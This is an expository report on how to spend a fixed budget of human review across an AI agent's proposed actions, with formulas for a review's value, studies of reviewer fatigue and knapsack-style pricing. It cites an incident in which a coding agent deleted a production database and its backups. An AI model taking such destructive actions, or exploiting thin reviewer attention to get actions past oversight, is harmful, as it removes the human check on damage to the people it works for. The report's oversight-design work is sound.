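# Allocating a fixed budget of human review across an AI agent's actions

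## Many agent actions and few human reviews

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking steps on its own, such as running commands, editing files, calling other software or moving money. Companies that deploy agents often require a person to approve some of these steps first. An agent can propose far more steps in a day than anyone can read carefully, so someone has to decide which ones a person checks. In this report, an action is one proposed step that has not yet taken effect, and a review is a person's check of one action, which can approve, correct or stop it.

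Developers using Claude Code, a programming agent, face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the form of approval prompts, and they approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless. But when Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell as sessions grew longer. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default on most plans. The testers worked in a prepared environment, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

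One such change can do great damage. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A reviewer could have prevented the loss by checking that one action, but not by checking a hundred others.

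Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes oversight as a resource-allocation problem as well as a classification problem, because every action sent to a person uses some of a limited supply of attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the same point about a supervisor of many agents, who cannot review every decision they make.

In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent move its billing system to new software, and the agent proposes 400 actions in one working day. Most are routine, such as reading a table definition, copying a batch of customer records or rerunning a test. A few are riskier, such as rewriting the rule that rounds sales tax, sending a live charge to test the payment connection or deleting the old invoice table. The engineer overseeing the migration has time to check only 20 actions properly, so the other 380 run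 on the agent's judgement alone.

### One decision, from proposal to execution

Suppose the agent proposes deleting the old invoice table as action 137, when the engineer has 11 reviews left. The software around the agent briefly holds the command, which comes with a score. In Turan's system, fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model gives the ambiguous ones a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go through, and the rest wait for a person. A rule that must stay within a review budget has to take into account the score, the 11 reviews left and the 263 actions still to come.

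The rule now either lets the deletion run at once or sends it to the engineer for review. In a review, the engineer reads the command and approves, changes or stops it. The number of remaining reviews then drops from 11 to 10, whereas it stays at 11 if the deletion runs unreviewed. The agent then proposes action 138.

The rule must select actions for review before the engineer has looked at them, so it relies on an estimate of what the review will find. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) built the same loop for automated checks, such as logging in to a supplier's portal to see whether an order has passed inspection. Their program scores the possible checks, selects those that fit the budget, deducts what they use, and only then receives the results. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a similar switch for coding agents, a gate that equals 1 at steps where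 the system stops to compare alternative actions with an automated verifier and 0 at steps where the agent's first choice runs directly. The verification rate is the gate's average over a run. For the billing engineer, the equivalent rate can be at most 5%.

### The problem in symbols

The review budget is the total number of reviews, or minutes of reviewing, available over the whole run. Counting in minutes matters when reviews differ in length. For example, reviewing a test command may take one minute, while reviewing a change to the tax rule may take fifteen. In the billing example, every review takes the same amount of time, so the budget is 20 reviews.

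| Symbol | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of actions in the run | 400 |
| x_t | 1 if action t gets a review, 0 if it passes | 1 or 0 for the deletion, t = 137 |
| c_t | cost of reviewing action t | 1 review |
| v_t | value of reviewing action t: the expected harm avoided, less what delay and wrong rejections cost | high for the deletion, near zero for a test run |
| v̂_t | the score: an estimate of v_t, available when the action arrives | the number that accompanies the command |
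| B | review budget | 20 |
| B_t | budget left just before action t | 11 at t = 137 |

The aim is to make the total value Σ v_t x_t as large as possible while the total cost stays within the budget:

Σ c_t x_t ≤ B, with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

The remaining budget starts at B_1 = B and is updated by B_{t+1} = B_t − c_t x_t. Some v_t are negative because reviewing a harmless command delays the migration and carries a small chance that the engineer wrongly rejects it. Such a review is not worth doing even when there is enough budget for it.

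An online policy decides on each action as it arrives, so x_t may depend only on action t, its score and everything that happened before it. *Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2022) uses this definition to study the multisecretary problem, in which an employer meets T candidates one at a time, may hire at most B of them, and cannot reverse a decision. The billing problem has the same structure, with actions in place of candidates and reviews in place of jobs.

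The engineer has less information than the employer in the multisecretary problem, who learns each candidate's exact ability before deciding and knows the distribution from which abilities come. A review policy has only the score. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the engineer's situation in this respect. Its system passes some decisions to a human expert at a cost c_t, keeps the total cost within B, and has to learn along the way how good the expert and the machine are. When the budget is short, the system can't defer every case where the expert is better, so it also has to judge whether the expert's advantage on a given case is worth the cost.

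### Regret

To say how well a policy did, one needs something to compare it with. An oracle is a better-informed allocation that serves as this yardstick, and any claim about regret has to state what the oracle knows. The oracle here knows all 400 review values at the start of the day and spends its 20 reviews on the highest; other oracles know less. Regret is the oracle's total value minus the policy's:

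Regret(T) = Σ v_t x_t* − Σ v_t x_t,

where x_t* stands for the oracle's choices. If the best 20 reviews would have avoided $100,000 of expected harm and the policy's 20 avoided $82,000, the regret is $18,000, or $45 per action.

The migration can be unsafe even when regret is low, because the oracle is also limited to 20 reviews. If 30 of the day's actions are dangerous, at least 10 go unreviewed even under the oracle. Regret measures how well a policy used the reviewer's time, not whether there was enough of it.

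Much of the theory is about how regret grows with the number of actions, T. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, which means the loss per action goes to zero. For example, one policy might have a regret of √T and another 0.1T, in whatever unit measures harm. Over 400 actions, the first loses 20 units, or 0.05 per action, and the second loses 40, or 0.1 per action. If the migration runs for a hundred such days, with 40,000 actions and 2,000 reviews, the first policy loses 200 units, or 0.005 per action. The second loses 4,000, which is still 0.1 per action, because it keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

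Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains sublinear regret the same way, as meaning that the algorithm performs as well as its benchmark on average. That benchmark is the best fixed decision in hindsight, which is much weaker than an oracle that can choose separately for each action.

The growth rate of regret can mislead for one day's work, because proofs usually leave a constant in front of it. Over 400 actions, a policy with regret 5√T loses 100 units, while one with regret 0.1T loses 40. The first policy pulls ahead only after 2,500 actions. For an engineer with a single migration to run, the constant matters as much as the rate.

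How fast regret must grow depends partly on whether the policy adjusts to its remaining budget. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) studies the hiring problem when candidates' values come from a known distribution with finitely many possible levels. It proves that an adaptive policy, which compares the remaining budget with the number of candidates still to come, can keep regret below a fixed bound however many candidates apply. For policies that do not adapt, the smallest achievable regret generally grows like the square root of the number of candidates. The result also assumes exact values, so it does not carry over directly to noisy scores, but it does give a reason to track B_t through the day.

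### Three simple rules and how they fail

An engineer without a policy might review the first 20 actions, most likely commands that only read data. This would use up the budget before the migration has properly started and leave the last 380 actions unchecked.

Reviewing every 20th action spreads the work across the day but ignores the scores, so the engineer reviews action 140 while the deletion at action 137 goes through unreviewed.

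The third idea is to review any action whose score ranks among the 20 highest so far. Each of the first 20 actions meets this condition when it arrives, so this rule selects the same actions as the first rule. Without the cap on reviews, and with scores in random order, it would call for about 79 reviews, roughly four times the engineer's budget.

A fixed threshold avoids that problem, since an early action with a low score no longer qualifies, but it can use up the budget too early. Di and colleagues simulated weeks in which an agent could make only 10 or 21 automated checks, about 5% and 10% of the number it would make without a limit. A threshold policy that ignored the remaining budget ran out of checks in all 30 test weeks. Across those weeks, 544 useful opportunities came up after the checks ran out under the smaller cap, and 277 under the larger. Spacing checks evenly also did badly,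 requiring 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks to match a policy trained on schedules for the whole week.

### Two links between decisions

These failures all occur because a review used now is not available later, so the right decision about action 137 depends on what actions 138 to 400 are likely to bring. This link, budget coupling, exists whenever the budget is fixed. How much it matters depends on how tight the budget is. In simulations by Di and colleagues, planning ahead added nothing once the agent could make 31 checks a week. In a separate test, they kept the cap at 21 and added 21 more events worth checking for, and planning ahead helped again, though only slightly.

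A shared review budget also links decisions across agents that have the same reviewer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents whose questions wait for one person, who can answer at most one per period. They prove that no ranking based on scoring each agent separately is optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue. If the billing engineer also oversaw a second agent, even a perfectly accurate score for the invoice deletion would not be enough to decide whether to review it.

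The other link, trajectory coupling, arises because a review can change the agent's later actions, how many there are, or how long they take to check. Suppose the engineer stops the deletion and tells the agent to keep every old table until the totals match. The agent then adds a dozen reconciliation steps and drops its plan to delete two more tables. From action 138 on, its actions differ from those that would have followed an approval. The day may have more than 400 actions, and some may take longer to check.

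A check can change what an agent built on a language model does next. *Wink* (2026), a system that detects and corrects misbehaviour in coding agents, adds its guidance to the record of the run, from which the model generates its next actions. The agent may then follow the correction or repeat the misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It also reports that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approvals, so earlier checks increase the number of decisions a person must make later.

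Budget coupling can occur without trajectory coupling. The benchmark behind the weekly simulations fixes its events in advance, so every policy faces the same opportunities whatever it checks. Similarly, rejecting one candidate in the multisecretary problem does not change the later ones. Comparing a policy with an oracle is straightforward when the list of actions is fixed. If reviews change the list, the oracle's reviews would have led the agent to take different actions that day, so it is not obvious which 400 actions the comparison should use.

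The standard tool for decisions that shape later situations is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the choices available in each state, the probability that each choice leads to each next state, and a reward for each choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and choice, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters. In the billing example, the state holds the position in the run, the remaining budget, the proposed action with its score, and whatever in the agent's history affects its next proposals. The choice is x_t and the reward is v_t x_t. A policy assigns a choice to every state, and the best policy can be found by working backwards. The value of a state, W(s), is the larger of two sums, one for reviewing and one for passing, each adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state.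 With budget coupling alone, x_t affects only the remaining budget, and 400 positions times 21 possible budgets (0 to 20) gives 8,400 combinations for each level of the score, which a computer handles easily. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the number of states can multiply with every task added, and exact solutions are practical only for small sets of tasks. Under trajectory coupling, x_t also changes the agent's history, including its edited files and past corrections, and nobody can list all the forms that history might take.

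## Estimate what one review is worth

To choose well among 400 actions, a policy needs an estimate of each review's value, which compares the expected loss if the action runs unreviewed with the expected loss if the engineer checks it first.

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, and H the harm it does if it is wrong and runs. Without a review, the expected loss is pH. In a review, the engineer catches the error with probability q, which leaves p(1 − q)H. The review also holds up the migration, at a cost d. If the action was right, which has probability 1 − p, the engineer may still reject it, with probability f and at a cost w. The expected loss with a review is therefore

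p(1 − q)H + d + (1 − p)fw.

Subtracting this from pH gives the value of the review:

v = pqH − d − (1 − p)fw.

The formula treats a caught error as harmless. If catching it only limits the damage, H should be the damage that the catch prevents. If an action can go wrong in several ways, each possible error needs its own pqH, because an engineer may notice a wrong table name at once but overlook a wrong date range.

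Here are three actions from the billing migration, with invented numbers. Each review costs $20 in delay, and the engineer wrongly rejects 10% of correct actions. A wrong rejection costs $100 for the test charge, $1,000 for the tax rule and $3,000 for the deletion, because rejecting the deletion would delay the switch to the new system.

| | Live test charge | New tax-rounding rule | Deleting the old invoice table |
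|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error, p | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Harm if it runs, H | $500 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm, pH | $150 | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| Probability of a catch, q | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Harm avoided, pqH | $135 | $1,500 | $6,400 |
| Delay | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Expected cost of a wrong rejection | $7 | $90 | $294 |
| Value of the review, v | $108 | $1,390 | $6,086 |

The test charge is the most likely to be wrong, but the company can refund it. The tax rule carries the most expected harm, but its error appears only for certain combinations of discounts and tax rates, so an engineer reading the code would rarely spot it. The deletion is the most valuable to review, even though it is the least likely to be wrong, because the loss would be severe and the engineer can easily see that the old and new totals don't match yet. A routine test run has a 2% chance of doing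 $50 of harm, so reviewing it is worth about −$29.

The order depends heavily on q. If the engineer could catch more than 41% of errors in the tax rule, for example by seeing how it changes last month's invoices, reviewing the rule would be worth more than reviewing the deletion.

The information shown to the reviewer can change q by that much. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests, wrongly rejected 8% of the legitimate ones, and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps caught 68%, wrongly rejected 12.5% and took 39 seconds. Another group saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequences.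 They caught 76%, wrongly rejected 14% and took 33 seconds, though their higher catch rate compared with the previous group could be due to chance. Showing more than the short description raised q, but it also raised the delay and the wrong rejections, so the estimate should include all three.

The probability of error usually comes from a model's score, which needs calibrating before it can serve as p. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that decides when an agent should recheck remembered facts before acting on them. Fitting the scores to known outcomes cut the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual error rates, from 0.32 to 0.08. A company can do the same with its own past reviews, although these cover only the actions that someone chose to check.

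Harm is partly a matter of judgement. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious one labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe, and they differed mostly in how much risk they would tolerate. Keeping p and H separate lets a company decide once how harmful losing the invoice table would be, so that each reviewer's tolerance for risk doesn't affect a combined score.

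### Risk and uncertainty as substitutes

It is simpler to review the actions with the highest risk scores, or those the model is least sure about, but ranking by risk can select errors that the available evidence can't correct. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the risk ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. They compared it with a value ranking, which multiplies risk by impact and by how easily the available evidence allows a correction, then divides by the cost of a review. With enough budget to review 20% of the answers, nearly all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong. But the evidence could correct only about 43 of those selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by value. After corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk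 ranking and 72% under the value ranking.

The value ranking did worse when Park and colleagues measured the harm left in place by weighting each unreviewed error by its severity, because the most severe errors in their benchmark were hard to correct. In the billing migration, the engineer can prevent harm by stopping an action without knowing how to fix it, so ease of correction should count only where stopping the action is not enough.

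A review also has no value if its result could not change what happens. Suppose the software runs a payment unless the chance of an error exceeds 20%. The model puts that chance at 3%, and the engineer's most worrying possible report would raise it to 10%. The engineer's opinion would improve the forecast, but the payment would run either way. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) calculate a score from the loss caused by keeping the model's original choice after hearing the human's opinion, averaged over the opinions the human might give. They prove that this average equals the value of consulting the human.

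They then tested the score on chest X-rays. They paired each of five radiologists with each of five medical conditions, making 25 pairs with about 350 test images each. A classifier decided every image except the 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% ranked highest for review, which went to the radiologist. They treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. The table shows the average gain per image over no review at the 5% budget, which is also the share of actions the billing engineer can review.

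| What the ranking uses | Both errors cost the same | Missed disease costs five times as much | False alarm costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the reader's opinion | 0.0459 | 0.0514 | 0.0029 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.0395 | 0.0490 | 0.0027 |
| The model's uncertainty | 0.0395 | 0.0429 | 0.0000 |
| Expected improvement in the prediction | 0.0209 | 0.0330 | 0.0000 |
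| Random choice | 0.0184 | 0.0313 | 0.0006 |

When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, ranking by uncertainty gained more than twice as much as random choice, and ranking by value gained 16% more than uncertainty. The gap widened when a missed disease counted more than a false alarm. At the 20% budget, ranking by value then gained 29% more than ranking by uncertainty. Ranking by how much the reader would improve the prediction did little better than chance at the 5% budget, even though it used the same estimates of what the reader would say as the value ranking.

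The billing migration most resembles the case in which missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm, since losing an invoice table does far more harm than wrongly delaying a command. In that case, a ranking that accounted for the severity of each error but didn't model the reader did nearly as well as the full value score. The two tied on 22 of the 25 pairs at the 5% budget, and the simpler ranking was very slightly ahead at 50%. When false alarms were the worse error, hardly any opinion could change a decision, so no ranking gained much. An engineer who can't yet model the reviewer can therefore still get much of the benefit by including the severity of the two errors in the score. Shah and colleagues had every radiologist's reading of every image to learn from, but a company that reviews 5% of its agent's actions won't have such complete data.

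In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can act alone or ask for support, which may come from a person, a tool or further information. They want it to ask as rarely as possible while missing no more than a set share of the cases in which support would have helped. They prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the probability that support would materially improve the result is above a threshold. Every request counts equally, so the agent meets the target with the fewest requests by making those most likely to help. Similarly, when reviews are limited and each uses the same amount of the budget, the policy should review the actions with the highest v until the budget is gone. Their measure counts how often support helps, whereas v also weights each case by the harm at stake.

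They also point out that the relevant uncertainty depends on both the agent and the people it can ask. The billing agent may be unsure what an old currency code meant, but if the engineer joined last year and doesn't know either, asking won't help. The agent may also be confident that nobody uses a table when the engineer knows that the finance team runs a report on it every quarter.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, reach a similar formula for predicting the scores that reviewers give to scientific papers. Under a linear model, the worth of a human opinion on one aspect of a paper is that aspect's relevance to the final score times the variation in human opinion that the AI's assessment does not explain. Human opinions on three well-chosen aspects predicted the final score almost as well as opinions on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by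 how far the AI and the human disagreed, did substantially worse. Disagreement can be a poor guide because some of it is predictable. If an AI always scores a point too high, for example, subtracting a point corrects it without a human opinion. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human opinions from existing reviews, so the accuracy figures are probably too high.

### When higher stakes stop favouring a review

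In the formula, v keeps rising with H, which is correct only if an unreviewed action always runs. If the software can also hold an action back without asking anyone, holding it back becomes the better choice once H is large enough.

Running the invoice deletion unreviewed has an expected cost of 0.02H. Reviewing it costs $314 in delay and wrong rejections, and leaves an expected harm of 0.004H because the engineer misses a fifth of the errors. Holding it back costs $3,000 if the deletion was fine, or $2,940 on average. Running is cheapest when H is below about $20,000, and reviewing is cheapest from there to about $656,000. Above that, the software should hold the deletion back without a review. If H is $1 million, even an approved deletion carries about $4,000 of expected harm, which is more than the cost of holding it back.

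Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that can proceed, verify or abstain, showing that demand for verification "can rise, then collapse" as the consequences grow. The collapse depends on the check being imperfect. If the check is perfect and uses few enough resources, verifying remains the best choice however high the stakes. Their experiments confirm the rise but not the collapse, which only the proof supports. With the action and the evidence unchanged, their gate verified 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

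Software that can hold actions back should compare a review with whichever costs less, running the action unreviewed or holding it. This lowers the value of reviewing the deletion from $6,086 to $1,026. Reviewing the tax rule would still leave $13,500 of expected harm, while holding it back costs about $900, so the agent should instead hold the rule until someone can test it on old invoices. When reviewers can't recognise an error, a better check helps more than extra reviews. In the billing example, unreviewed actions still run, so the original formula applies.

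### How reviewing more lowers the catch rate

So far q has been a fixed number for each action. In practice it also depends on how many reviews the reviewer has already done.

In the largest experiment on this, an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. They were not working in their own codebases, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from tracking individuals as they tired. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since the study supported a change to its product.

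When a reviewer sees only the actions an automated filter has let through, q is the reviewer's catch rate on the dangerous actions the filter missed, which can be much lower than the overall catch rate. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%.

People can do much better in a short session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or deny all 18 actions of a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, in 142 seconds altogether. A single catch rate would hide wide differences between actions, since 79% of participants blocked a public post about the user's trip but only 12% blocked an unrequested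 call to the airport.

Yan's participants had fewer prompts than many of Anthropic's testers, and a far larger share of those prompts were for unwanted actions. That larger share may matter as much as the smaller number of prompts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when targets were rarer, people labelling data missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. A policy that sends the engineer only high-scoring actions makes dangerous ones more common among those reviewed, so the engineer may catch a larger share of the dangerous actions but also wrongly reject more safe ones.

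*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change over months of real work. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

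### A simulated reviewer who tires

If attention declines with use, reviewing more actions can let more harm through. Turan simulated this on the 125 labelled actions, 83 of which were dangerous. In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

q(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)), where n is the number of reviews so far.

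Turan then varied the share of actions sent for review. As the share grows, safety first rises because fewer dangerous actions run unchecked. It then falls because the reviewer uses up their best attention on safe actions and misses dangerous ones later.

| Reviews before the decline, C | Safest share to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
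| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that the inverted U follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve also overstates how well reviewers do at the start, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. But the relative declines are similar. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70%, from 17% to 5%, and the curve falls by 80%, from 100% to 20%. The safest shares of 64% and 72% do not carry over to the billing migration, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous. Turan took the idea of a tiring expert from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which compared its fatigue curves with clinical data but also tested its system on simulated experts.

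### A busy reviewer who does not tire

A catch rate can fall without any fatigue, as Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show with a model of reviewers who have other work waiting. In their model, each extra minute of checking finds a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, so that r units of time reduce the probability of an error from p to p·e^(−kr), where k measures the reviewer's skill. Each unit of time costs a, because it delays everything else in the queue. The first moment of checking reduces expected harm at the rate kpH, so it is worthwhile only if

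p > a/(kH).

Below this threshold, the reviewer approves the work without reading it. Above it, the best review time is r = (1/k) ln(kpH/a), which gives a catch rate of 1 − a/(kpH). A longer queue raises a, so the threshold rises and the reviewer spends less time on everything above it.

In the numerical example, the threshold rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9% as risky work becomes more common and the queue grows. By the formula above, the catch rate for an item with a 50% chance of error falls from 79% to 34%. The reviewer in this model is rested and makes the best use of the available time, so a break would not help, but a shorter queue would.

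Overestimating q can also lead a company to plan for too few reviews. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases business agents would have to send to people to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. If the extra reviews lower the success rate further, the company will need still more reviews and may never reach its target.

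### Setting the review budget

Anthropic's two figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, with the dangerous actions spread evenly among them, and the reviewer catches 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Reviewing everything catches

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

of the dangerous actions. A reviewer who checks only 20 actions, all at the 17% rate, catches more than this if those 20 contain more than about 47% of the danger (0.08/0.17). Twenty actions picked at random would contain 10%, so the score has to do nearly five times better than chance. If the smaller number of reviews let the person work with the 59.6% catch rate of Yan's participants, the 20 actions would need to contain only about 13% of the danger.

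Twenty may not be the best number, though. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring actions contain 60% of the danger and the top 50 contain 80%. At a catch rate of 17%, reviewing 20 catches 10.2% of the danger and reviewing 50 catches 13.6%. Reviewing all 200 catches only 8%, because the catch rate falls to 8%. The budget should grow until additional reviews start to lower the catch rate on the others.

To find that point, let G(B) be the total expected harm in the B actions chosen for review, q(B) the average catch rate when the reviewer does B reviews, and m the average cost of delay and wrong rejections per review. The whole budget is worth q(B)G(B) − mB. Adding one more review gains

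q(B + 1) × [G(B + 1) − G(B)],

which is the harm it catches itself, and loses

[q(B) − q(B + 1)] × G(B) + m,

which is the harm the engineer now misses in the other reviews, plus the cost of the extra one. B should rise only while the gain is larger than the loss.

Suppose the billing engineer's 20 chosen actions carry $125,000 of expected harm, the average catch rate is 80% and m is $100. The next action on the list carries $2,000. If a 21st review lowered the average catch rate to 79%, it would gain $1,580 and lose $1,350, so it would be narrowly worth adding. If it lowered the rate to 78%, it would gain $1,560 and lose $2,600, so the engineer should stop at 20 even with time to spare.

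The available hours therefore set only an upper limit on B. Within that limit, a company has to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with the number of reviews, for example by inserting fake dangerous commands that never run, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's testers had become much less careful by 50 prompts, but that number is a poor guide to B because approving a prompt takes seconds and the engineer's reviews take minutes. Neither Anthropic's study nor Turan's model covers recovery after a break, so a company that wants to budget the morning and afternoon separately should also test whether its reviewers recover in between. If the engineer's catch rate drops sharply after 12 reviews, B should be close to 12, and a second person should do the rest.

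## Put a price on the review budget

Suppose for now that the company has set the budget and the engineer knows every action in advance, along with the value and length of each review. If all reviews take equally long, the engineer should choose the most valuable ones until the time runs out. The choice is harder when lengths differ, because one long review can take the place of two short ones that are worth more together.

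Here are six actions from the migration, with invented values. The engineer has 9 minutes, and reviewing all six would take 17.

| Action | Value of the review | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 3 | $30 |
| B | $80 | 4 | $20 |
| C | $45 | 3 | $15 |
| D | $40 | 4 | $10 |
| E | $12 | 2 | $6 |
| F | $5 | 1 | $5 |

### The knapsack problem

The engineer wants to maximize Σ v_t x_t while keeping Σ c_t x_t ≤ 9, where each x_t is 0 or 1. This is the knapsack problem. Six actions allow only 64 combinations, and the best one that fits the budget is A, B and E, which takes exactly 9 minutes and is worth $182.

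The problem becomes easier if the engineer may review part of an action, so that x_t can be any number from 0 to 1. This relaxed version is a linear program, meaning the objective and the limits are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by constants. To solve it, the engineer reviews actions in descending order of value per minute. Reviewing A and B takes 7 minutes, and the last 2 minutes cover two-thirds of C. The total is 90 + 80 + 30 = $200.

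Two-thirds of a review may be useless in practice, but $200 is still an upper limit on the value of any choice of whole reviews, because the relaxed problem allows all of those choices too.

### From a budget to a price

The Lagrangian replaces the time limit with a charge. The engineer pays a price λ for each minute of reviewing and receives the same amount for each minute left over:

L(x, λ) = Σ v_t x_t + λ(B − Σ c_t x_t) = λB + Σ (v_t − λc_t) x_t.

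In the expression on the right, each action has a term of its own, and reviewing one action does not affect the term of another. To make L as large as possible, the engineer therefore reviews each action whose term is positive:

review action t when v_t > λc_t.

At $15 a minute, reviewing A costs $45 and is worth $90, and reviewing B costs $60 and is worth $80, so the engineer reviews both. Reviewing C costs exactly what it is worth, and reviewing D, E or F costs more than it is worth.

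When the whole list of actions is known, a knapsack problem can be solved without the price. *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (Karlin, Mathieu and Nguyen, 2010) notes that efficient algorithms can get as close to the best choice as anyone likes. But these algorithms need the whole list, whereas the price rule needs only λ and the action at hand. If λ is about right, we can decide whether to review action 137 before seeing action 138.

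### Why the price gives an upper bound

For a given price, the largest possible value of L is

g(λ) = λB + Σ max(0, v_t − λc_t).

This is called the dual function. No allocation within the budget can be worth more than g(λ), whatever the price, as long as it isn't negative. The proof takes one line:

Σ v_t x_t ≤ Σ v_t x_t + λ(B − Σ c_t x_t) = λB + Σ (v_t − λc_t) x_t ≤ g(λ).

The first step adds a quantity that cannot be negative, the price multiplied by any unused time. The last step replaces each action's term with its largest possible value. This result, called weak duality, holds for both whole and partial reviews.

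In the example, a price of $20 gives an upper bound of $210 and a price of $10 gives $205. At $15, the bound is

g(15) = 9 × 15 + (90 − 45) + (80 − 60) = 135 + 45 + 20 = $200.

This is the lowest bound that any price gives, and it equals the relaxed optimum. The two are always equal for linear programs, a property called strong duality.

The engineer can also use the inequality to calculate the cost of each departure from the price rule. Each unused minute costs λ, and a review worth less than its price costs the difference. If the engineer reviews only A and B, 2 minutes go unused at $15 each, which accounts for the $30 difference between $170 and $200. Adding E fills those 2 minutes, but it uses $30 of time on a review worth $12, which accounts for the $18 difference between $182 and $200.

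Li, Sun and Ye (2021), in *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks*, use the same accounting for a decision-maker who has to learn each option's value by trying it. They prove that regret is at most the total shortfall from choosing poor options plus the leftover resources valued at their dual prices. A policy can therefore lose value by leaving budget unused as well as by choosing poor options.

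### When the price is zero

The two ends of the inequality are equal only if both steps are equalities. This requires that either the budget is used up or λ is zero, and that the engineer fully reviews every action worth more than its price and skips every action worth less. These conditions are called complementary slackness. Only an action worth exactly its price, such as C, can get a partial review. With 20 minutes for these six actions, the engineer would have 3 left over, so an extra minute would be worth nothing and λ would be zero.

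Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, saw this happen while training a coding agent to ask a simulated user about unclear instructions. They limited the average number of questions per task, raising the price λ during training when the agent exceeded the limit and lowering it when the agent asked fewer. The price stayed above zero for budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 questions and was about zero for budgets above one. A second limit, an average of four turns per task, never had a positive price because the average never rose above 3.33.

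### What one more minute is worth

In the relaxed problem, λ is the value that one more minute would add. Here, a tenth minute would let the engineer finish reviewing C, which adds $15. With whole reviews, the gain from a single minute can be very different.

| Minutes available | Relaxed optimum | Best whole-number choice | Actions in that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $170 | $170 | A, B |
| 8 | $185 | $175 | A, B, F |
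| 9 | $200 | $182 | A, B, E |
| 10 | $215 | $215 | A, B, C |
| 11 | $225 | $220 | A, B, C, F |

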